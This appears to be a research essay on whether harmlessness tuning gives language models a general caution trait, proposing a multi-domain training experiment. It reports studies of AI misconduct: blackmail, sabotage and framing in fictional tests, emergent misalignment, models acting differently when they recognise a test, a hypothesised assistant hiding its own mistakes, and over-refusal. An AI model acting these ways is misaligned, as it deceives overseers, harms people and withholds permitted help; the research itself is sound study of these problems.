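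The strictest version of this idea treats training as Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds toward whichever hypothesis predicts it better. Suppose a model starts with even odds between two characters, one timid about everything and the other bold but decent. Both would refuse to help with a bank robbery 99% of the time, so even a thousand refusals would leave the odds unchanged. But suppose the timid character would add a warning to an ordinary answer about marathons 90% of the time, and the bold one only 30%. One such warning raises the probability of the timid character to 75%, and three raise it to 96%. On this account, refusals alone wouldn't teach general timidity, but hesitant answers in the same data might. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, partly because later training also creates some internal features that the pretrained model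 lacked.

Some of the best evidence cited for the idea that training shapes a model's general character comes from changing what the examples imply about that character. Training a model on insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, but not if the users in the examples ask for such code. Writing flawed code unasked suggests malice, while an obliging programmer would write it on request.

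If models infer character like this, the correlations between people's risk-taking in different domains become more relevant than they were to the effect of a safety course on a person. The course acts on the person directly, but a model that has learned which traits go together in people could apply the same pattern to the assistant. In the student samples of Weber and colleagues, we would expect someone two standard deviations below average in ethical risk-taking to be below average in the other domains too, by about:

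- 1.2 to 1.3 standard deviations in health
- 0.9 to 1.0 in finance
- 0.7 to 0.9 in recreation
- 0.1 to 0.6 in social risks

Caution learned from harmful requests should spread to every domain, but more weakly outside ethics and perhaps hardly at all in social life. The figures behind this prediction are only a rough guide, because they come from students' questionnaires and because pretraining text may make people seem more consistent than they are.

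Bad advice also spreads to different degrees. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about other subjects, including cooking, DIY, computer security and social problems. The rates of unsafe answers roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

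where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, α is a baseline, and β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. For OLMo-3, trained on medicine and tested on sports, β was 0.82. Suppose its unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, which is one standard deviation, and its unsafe sports answers started at 10%. The sports rate would then rise to about 32%.

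Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread almost completely, so some traits seem to carry over more readily than others, though they did not test caution. They also found that unsafe advice spread less when training could change only the last three layers of the model, even though the examples were the same. How far a behaviour spreads therefore can't depend only on what the examples imply about the assistant's character.

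The role a model plays during training also affects how widely that training spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that bringing a role closer to the model's default persona made later training spread more widely in all nine conditions. Developers usually do harmlessness tuning in the default persona, so it may spread further than training in an unusual role would.

But a model can also learn a cautious behaviour without becoming generally cautious. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on questions that included some unanswerable ones. Half of the training prompts told it to say "I don't know" to those. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model may have learned to admit ignorance only when instructed, whereas a generally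 cautious model should do so without being told.

### The worry about self-protection

Anthropic uses similar reasoning about character in Claude's constitution, where it worries that always recommending professional help could teach a model to protect itself from blame. This is a hypothesis, and none of the experiments described here tests it directly.

If training makes an assistant self-protective, its caution should vary by domain. It would hedge its advice about health, money and dangerous sports, where a user might blame it for a bad outcome, and it would avoid contradicting people in authority. But it would have no reason to turn down a favourable gamble for tokens, and it might become more willing to take an ethical risk, such as hiding its own mistake.

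The closest experiments are about misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on good behaviour without the reasoning generalised surprisingly little, which is some evidence against the idea that narrow training always has broad effects. The result doesn't show that training on a bad rule would be harmless, because the researchers trained the model only on behaviour they wanted.

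Conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked even better. Training on 3 million tokens of these reduced the model's misconduct to about 1%, a rate that took about 85 million tokens of the similar situations to reach. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, because without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

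Learning to advise other people therefore changed how the model itself acted, as we would expect if the training had changed its character. But both the advice and the tests were about ethics, so we can't tell from the experiment whether caution would spread from ethics to money. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's earlier harmlessness training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, had not carried over well to situations where Claude could use software tools.

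Other researchers have found less benefit from teaching reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b the same five rules in three ways. One version gave no reason, another said the constitution assigned the rules, and the third based them on American interests. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. The appeal to American interests was rather artificial, though, so a more natural reason might have worked better.

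*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) raises a similar doubt. The researchers trained six models on documents about a value, such as affordability or support for America, and then on a narrow preference for cream cheese. The documents clearly shifted the models' general behaviour, but the researchers found only weak evidence that they changed what the models learned from the narrow training. Developers therefore can't yet count on explaining a cautious rule to control how far it spreads.

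### Recognising harmful requests

Harmlessness tuning might not affect a model's attitude to risk at all. The model could instead learn to detect harmful requests and refuse them, much as a spam filter detects and blocks spam. It would then look more cautious about ethical risks and about health risks that resemble self-harm, but hardly more cautious about investments, most sports or disagreeing with a boss.

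Research on models' activations gives this explanation some support. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along two different directions in their activations. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it represented harmfulness. In the 2025 study, the researchers gave models a harmless instruction and then asked whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that harmfulness directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike (see the summary of the paper). A model may therefore refuse in much the same way whatever the subject, while judging different kinds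 of harm separately.

One weakness of this test is that "No" was both the original answer and a common way to refuse. Steering towards refusal might have left the model's judgement unchanged, or just made "No" more likely. If harmlessness tuning also makes "No" more likely, it could contribute to the habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in everyday dilemmas. Such a habit could appear even where there is no risk. For example, Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 working out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answering "No", and then correcting itself.

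Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the origins of moral understanding and refusal in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. He measured how similar two directions are by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if at right angles. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999 to its final pretrained form. But the direction for refusal was mostly new, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model.

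When deciding whether to refuse, OLMo-3 used a narrow signal of harm and little of the broader moral content it used to judge right and wrong. We would expect this if harmlessness tuning had mostly added a harm detector and a refusal response. However, the main test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, and Llama seemed to use broader moral content. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, detecting harm and producing a refusal involve directions almost at right angles to each other, with cosines of at most 0.10.

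Mistaken refusals seem to vary more across tasks than correct ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, the refusals shared one direction in the model's representations across tasks. Refusals of harmless requests, such as analysing the sentiment of a violent sentence, had different directions for different tasks. If mistaken refusals came from a single general reluctance, we would expect these directions to be more alike.

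Mistral bet less after training on harmlessness examples. This is hard to explain if the training only taught it to recognize harmful requests, since a question about how much of $10 to bet doesn't contain one. But without a neutral control, we can't be sure that the harmlessness content caused the change.

### A shared representation of risk

If a model uses the same internal representation of risk for many decisions, training that changes that representation could affect all of them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 9B. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different odds, pairing each gamble it picked with a new one for the next choice. They estimated its preferences from these choices, then found activation patterns that matched those preferences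 and used them as steering vectors.

Steering in one direction made the model more willing to take risks in four other gambles, including some with losses, and steering in the opposite direction made it less willing. Steering also shifted the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities were in ethics, finance, health, sports and social life, from cheating in an exam to bungee jumping. The model's writing changed too. It described riding a motorcycle as "very exhilarating" when steered towards risk, and wrote that riding one "is not for everyone" when steered away from risk.

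The effect therefore extended well beyond the gambles used to find the vectors. If harmlessness tuning changed the same representation, we would expect a model to see more danger and become more cautious in all five domains. However, Zhu and colleagues pooled the ratings, so we can't tell whether all five domains changed equally. The ratings also measure perceived risk, not willingness to take risks, and the vectors could have changed them by pushing the model towards higher or lower numbers in general.

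Zhu and colleagues also built a separate vector for each layer of the model. The best vector for changing the model's choices between gambles came from a layer near the end, while the best one for changing its ratings of danger came from a layer near the beginning. The model may therefore use related information for both tasks without a single internal mechanism controlling both.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors for changing models' choices had little effect on how the models described themselves, which is some evidence against a shared representation. Zhu and colleagues compared their vectors only with others meant to capture risk, not with random ones as Kocielnik and colleagues did, so some of the broad effect in Gemma could come from strong steering in general. Even if a shared representation exists, nobody seems to have measured whether harmlessness tuning changes it.

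### Calculating the expected value

A model can have a cautious attitude that barely shows in its gambles. Suppose its log-odds of taking a gamble (a measure of probability that is 0 at 50%) are

k × (expected value − sure amount) − c

where k is how strongly it responds to the calculation and c is a trained reluctance to gamble. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the sure amount is the expected value minus c/k. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, a reluctance of c = 2 gives a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens if k is 1, but 9.8 if k is 10. Training in reasoning could raise k and make the model look almost neutral without changing its reluctance.

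This explanation predicts larger differences between question formats than between domains. When a question stated the odds, the model would look nearly risk-neutral whether the subject was money, medicine or sport, and it would look cautious only when the question gave no numbers. Newer models do tend to choose more neutrally between gambles, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that reasoning caused the change. None of the experiments described here trained a model to reason and measured its attitude to risk before and after. In the nearest example of reasoning overriding a trained response, Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, could argue itself into or out of refusing.

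But reasoning doesn't always make models risk-neutral. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before choosing investments, two became more risk-averse. A model can also calculate what money is worth to a cautious person, and Dhoot and colleagues trained characters that were meant to do this. So reasoning may help a model act on a cautious attitude instead of hiding it.

### Several mechanisms in one model

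Character inference and a shared representation of risk could be two descriptions of the same process. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that training can change a model's character through representations the model learned in pretraining. If one of those represents attitude to risk, training that makes the assistant more timid could work partly by changing that representation.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that, in two small models, the character a model adopts affects whether it expresses a refusal, even though the internal directions for character and refusal are nearly at right angles. Yet refusal doesn't seem to depend entirely on the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject. They suggest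 that the assistant's traits may have carried over to other text, or that training may have added something like a content filter.

The harmful requests in a model's training data could therefore teach it to refuse, while the warnings in the same data make it slightly timid. Later reasoning training could then hide the timidity whenever a question states the odds. Such a model would refuse to help with a robbery and give hesitant advice about skydiving and shares, but still take a favourable bet for tokens. Removing unnecessary warnings from the training data might make its advice less timid without making it more likely to help with the robbery.

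## What experiment would separate a general trait from domain-bound shifts?

Researchers could train each copy of a model to refuse harmful requests in a different area, then measure how much risk each copy takes in all five DOSPERT domains. If learning to refuse harmful requests about money also made a copy more cautious about skydiving, caution would have spread beyond the area it was trained in. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but other studies have tried most of its parts. With a small open model, it would take about 80 short training runs, which a university group could probably afford.

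### Five kinds of training

Every copy should start from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model that follows instructions but has had as little safety training as possible. If the checkpoint already refuses every harmful request, more refusals have little left to change. The researchers might have to make this checkpoint themselves, by training an open pretrained model on ordinary questions and answers. They would then compare five kinds of further training:

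1. Full harmlessness data: refusals of harmful requests from all five domains.
2. Single-domain harmlessness data: refusals from one domain only, with a separate group of copies for each domain.
3. Helpfulness data: good answers to ordinary requests.
4. Neutral data: questions about a subject such as geography, with the same length and format as the harmlessness data.
5. No further training.

Full harmlessness data are closest to what developers use, but they can't separate the hypotheses. Because these data cover all five domains, a copy that became more cautious in every domain might have learned one general trait or five separate habits. If a copy trained only to refuse requests about money also became more likely to avoid skydiving, that would suggest a general trait, since its training didn't directly teach it to avoid skydiving.

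The single-domain examples have to be about harm, not risk. In finance, they should be requests for help with fraud or share-price manipulation. An example that warns a user against buying shares would teach financial caution directly, so a later fall in financial risk-taking wouldn't be a side effect of learning to refuse.

The neutral data provide a control that *AI as Decision-Maker* lacked. This control is needed because even training on good answers changes a model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, and the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Kaplan therefore compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct answers to the same questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used the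 same kind of control for 12 of its 13 training sets.

That control won't work here because reversing the refusals would train the model to comply with harmful requests. The neutral questions have to differ in content from the harmlessness examples, but they can still match their format. If 60% of the harmlessness examples are short refusals, 60% of the geography questions could omit information needed to answer them, so that the right reply is a short "I can't tell". A difference between the two groups would then be hard to attribute to practice in declining.

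All the trained copies also need the same number of examples and training steps. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that when narrow training made models misbehave in unrelated areas, the misbehavior appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. Copies trained for longer could therefore show wider effects, whatever their examples were about. Testing checkpoints saved during training would show whether caution also spreads only late.

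Before measuring risk, the researchers should test whether each copy refuses new harmful requests in its own domain and in the other four. A copy trained on fraud that also refuses to help with stalking has learned something close to full harmlessness, so its results would need a different interpretation.

### Questions that tell caution from habit

Each copy should describe itself, make choices and give advice in all five domains. In some questions the cautious option should be to hold back, and in others it should be to act:

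| Domain | Caution means holding back from | Caution means |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Putting savings into a friend's new business | Insuring a house against fire |
| Health and safety | Riding a motorcycle without a helmet | Seeing a doctor about chest pain |
| Social | Criticising a manager in a meeting | Apologising before a quarrel gets worse |
| Ethical | Copying a colleague's work | Reporting one's own mistake before it hurts a customer |
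| Recreational | Joining a climb beyond one's ability | Calling for rescue when a storm traps the group |

A model that prefers doing nothing would look cautious about the friend's business and reckless about the chest pain.

The direction of the rating scale matters too. Meyer and colleagues separate a trait from a preference for high or low numbers by combining two kinds of question. Let F be a model's average rating when a high number means taking a risk, and C its average when a high number means caution. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint,

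risk-taking = 4 + (F − C)/2

number habit = (F + C)/2 − 4

Here is how two copies might look, with invented numbers:

| | F | C | Risk-taking | Number habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Copy A after training | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Copy B after training | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

DOSPERT has only the first kind of question, so both copies would seem to have become one point more cautious. But only copy A has, since copy B just gives lower numbers to every question.

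Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half the questions, though they haven't tested this. Reversing it for every question doesn't solve the problem, because the cautious answer is still always at the same end of the scale. Another option is to reword the question. A cautious model should give a high number when asked how likely it is to see a doctor and a low number when asked how likely it is to put off the visit.

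Choices between gambles need similar balancing. Meyer and colleagues found that answers to behavioural tasks also stopped looking consistent once the risky option was A as often as B. Fish and colleagues swapped the two options in half of their lottery questions, which would cancel out a habit of picking the first.

The gambles should also have the same odds and expected value in every domain. For example, the model could choose between a guaranteed 5 units and an even chance of 10 or nothing, where a unit is $100, a day without pain or an hour of good skiing. Five days without pain may be worth more or less than $500, but this matters little if the researchers compare trained and neutral copies of the model within each domain.

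Ethical risks are harder to fit into this format. Suppose a salesperson can file an honest report for a guaranteed $500 bonus, or an inflated one that earns $1,000 unless somebody checks it. A model that rejects the inflated report even when there is almost no chance of a check is avoiding dishonesty rather than risk. The researchers should therefore vary the odds of a check widely and report the results for ethical choices separately.

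For advice, another model can judge which option each reply recommends, but relying on one judge makes the results look too certain. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications because they ignored variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Using several judges and prompts would help. Refusals should be counted separately, as Domingues and colleagues did, because a copy that declines to discuss skydiving hasn't advised against it.

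If the model can reason before answering, the researchers should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, then tested whether it would turn down money, access or power that it didn't need. With reasoning on, it turned them down 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. Researchers who tested only with reasoning on might likewise miss caution that a model had learned from harmlessness data.

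### What a model thinks is dangerous

If the copies also rate the benefit and danger of each activity, the equation Weber and colleagues used for people can show whether training changed how dangerous the model rates an activity or how strongly it avoids activities it rates as dangerous.

Suppose that before training, a model rates the risk of skydiving at 3 out of 5, and each point of perceived risk lowers its willingness by 0.3. If training raises the rating to 5, willingness falls by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the rating stays at 3 but each point now lowers willingness by 0.5, willingness also falls by (0.5 − 0.3) × 3 = 0.6. Because the drop is the same, the experiment needs the risk ratings to distinguish the two cases. The larger effect per point would be evidence of a general caution trait if it appeared in every domain.

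*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes tests in which a model assesses the danger just before it makes a decision, in tasks such as steering a drone through uncertain wind. Writing about what might go wrong could itself make the model more cautious. Asking for the assessment in a separate conversation would avoid this. The experiment would also need many activities in each domain, since estimates from only a few are noisy.

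### Separating the shared part from the domain parts

The effect of each kind of training on each domain can be written as

shift in domain d = L × S + D + noise

S is the shared part, which affects every domain. L is the loading of domain d, or how strongly that domain responds to S. D is the part that affects only domain d. The equation has the same form as the bifactor model, but it describes changes caused by training instead of differences between people.

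One group of copies isn't enough to solve it, because five separate domain parts could explain any five shifts. The five single-domain groups give a table of 25 shifts, with training domains down the side and test domains across the top. If domain parts occur only where the training and test domains match, the other 20 cells depend on nine unknown numbers: five shared parts, one for each kind of training, and four loadings. (The fifth loading follows if we set their average to 1.) A poor fit might mean, for instance, that ethics and health affect each other but not the other domains.

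The table below uses invented numbers and shows three of the five training domains. Each number is a shift in risk-taking on the 1–7 scale, compared with the neutral copies. For the general trait, the shared part is −0.5 and the loadings are 1.2 for ethics and health, 1.0 for finance and recreation, and 0.6 for social risks. The first five columns of numbers come from questions where a low number is the cautious answer. The last column averages all domains on questions where a high number is the cautious answer.

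| Hypothesis and training domain | Ethical | Health | Financial | Recreational | Social | High number is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trait, trained on ethics | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| General trait, trained on health | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| General trait, trained on finance | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Domain-bound, trained on ethics | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
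| Domain-bound, trained on health | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Domain-bound, trained on finance | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Surface habit, any training domain | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the trait is general, the results are the same whichever domain is used for training. If the shifts are domain-bound, most of the change appears where the training and test domains match, and the rest appears between ethics and health, which resemble each other. The surface habit differs clearly from the general trait only in the last column.

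Real results would probably mix general and domain-specific shifts. Suppose that training on health lowers risk-taking by 1.0 in health and by 0.3 in both finance and recreation. Finance and recreation have loadings of 1.0 on the general trait, so the trait fell by 0.3. Health has a loading of 1.2, so the general trait accounts for 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 of the fall in health. Harmlessness tuning would then have produced some general caution, but most of the fall in health, the remaining 0.64, would be specific to that domain.

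Researchers have found both narrow and broad shifts from other kinds of training. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples where a behaviour is appropriate, such as sharing research data, and tested them on cases where it isn't, such as sharing the data of an app's users. In Qwen3-8B, the privacy examples raised the rate of bad answers about privacy from 0.2% to 15.3%. The rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.3% for gender equality and from 6.3% to 6.7% for physical safety. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside their training domains.

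Bakman and colleagues also found that adding privacy examples fixed the privacy problem, but adding general safety examples didn't reliably fix it, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. If excess caution is domain-bound too, a developer might have to correct it one domain at a time.

The researchers should tabulate self-descriptions, choices and advice separately. If the shift shared across domains appeared only in self-descriptions, training would have changed how the model talks about itself without producing a general caution trait.

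### Why the training run is the unit

Asking one trained copy of a model 10,000 questions would give a very precise average, but only for that copy. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a second copy trained on the same data might turn out differently. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines the unit of replication as a training run from one seed, the number that fixes these random choices. Checkpoints saved during one run are repeated measurements of that run, so they don't count as separate replications.

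Suppose that copies trained on the same data differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and that answers within a copy vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of a group's average is then

√(0.2² / number of runs + 1.5² / total answers)

With one run and 10,000 answers, the standard error for each group is about 0.20, nearly all of it from variation between runs. Spreading the same number of answers over ten runs lowers it to 0.065. Kaplan defines the smallest change that a study can reliably detect as 2.8 standard errors. For the difference between two groups, that is about 0.79 points with one run each and 0.26 with ten. The invented shifts of 0.3 to 0.6 points would therefore be reliably detectable only with ten runs, and the smallest of them only just.

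*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for one 35-billion-parameter model, runs with different seeds differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or training method. Three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would have narrowed the interval to about 3.0 to 8.0.

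Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, using the same seed for the harmful version and its control, so they argue that training randomness can't explain a difference between the two. This seems too optimistic, since a different seed might have changed the size of the difference, and one pair of runs can't show by how much.

Questions aren't independent either. Kaplan had another model write six versions of each question and treated the six as one unit, because a model that answers one version cautiously will probably answer the others the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that, for one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample more than a hundredfold. The analysis therefore has to allow for variation between runs and between questions.

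The experiment needs 80 runs, ten for each of eight kinds of training (full harmlessness, five single domains, helpfulness and neutral). The untrained checkpoint needs no extra runs. The study would be worth repeating with another family of models, because the same training on gambles had very different effects on Qwen and Gemma.

If the shift is domain-bound, some changes should also be close to zero, and a statistically non-significant result isn't enough to show this. The researchers should decide in advance how small a shift has to be to count as none, say 0.2 points. With ten runs per group, a measured shift of exactly zero would rule out true shifts larger than about 0.16 points, so the study could support the claim that caution had stayed within its domain.

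### Does the questionnaire still mean the same thing?

Comparing scores before and after training assumes the questionnaire measures the same thing both times. Suppose harmlessness tuning teaches a model to respond negatively whenever alcohol comes up. Its rating for drinking heavily at a party would fall, and so would its health score, even if its willingness to take other health risks hadn't changed.

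Psychologists call the necessary condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, define it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for a level of that trait and g for the group. The equation means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers in every group. In this experiment the groups are the copies before and after training.

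Testing this requires many respondents, and one model is only one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had each model answer a questionnaire as 50 invented people with known personalities. Researchers could do the same with people who differ in how much risk they take, before and after harmlessness tuning. They would then fit three increasingly strict statistical models:

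1. The same questions belong together before and after training.
2. Each question is also equally strongly related to the trait.
3. The level of the trait at which an answer moves from, say, 3 to 4 is also the same.

The third condition, threshold invariance, is the usual standard for comparing averages when the answers are ratings, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025). At each step, researchers check how much worse the stricter model fits. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) does this using the change in the comparative fit index, among other methods. A fall of more than 0.01 in the index commonly counts as a failure.

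A high reliability score can't replace this test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes earlier research in which models' answers to a personality questionnaire seemed consistent but lacked the structure found in people's answers. But requiring perfect invariance may be too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that a widely used index of human values fails the test across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement.

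If only a few questions changed meaning, the researchers could leave them out and see whether the result held. If most did, they would have to rely on choices and advice. Using the 50 invented people tests how a model plays characters, so the questionnaire could work well for them and still fail for the model's default answers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer differently if it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five questions to identify a personality survey with over 90% accuracy, and that models' answers shifted towards what people consider desirable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

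If every copy reacted to tests in the same way, the effect would mostly cancel out when the copies are compared. But harmlessness tuning could change that reaction, because many of its examples come from people deliberately probing the model and closely resemble test questions. A copy might learn to be careful when someone seems to be checking on it, and it would then look cautious in general on every questionnaire.

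Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough to rule this out. In Kaplan's experiments, mentions of being tested rose to 75% in one condition where the model's behaviour didn't change. Conversely, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that learning about evaluations in training may make a model act more safely even if it never mentions them. With open models, researchers can also examine activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use these to distinguish tests from ordinary use in all six models studied.

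A more direct check is to present the same decision in two forms, once as a survey question and once as a message from an ordinary user, with typing errors and irrelevant details. Each version should have its own conversation, so that a series of risk questions doesn't reveal that it's a test. Kaplan used a weaker version of this check. His questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but the changes were no larger on the most test-like questions than on the rest.

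Questions about wrongdoing need an extra safeguard because the desirable answer is obvious. Okada and colleagues paired statements that people would find about equally desirable and asked models which was more accurate. When they told models to make the best possible impression, answers to these pairs shifted much less than ordinary ratings did. A risk questionnaire could similarly ask whether a model would be more likely to exaggerate on a job application or keep extra change from a shop. Such pairs can't show whether a model has become more cautious about everything, since it has to choose one option. But pairing an ethical risk with an equally undesirable financial one could show whether training had made the model avoid the ethical risk more than the financial one.
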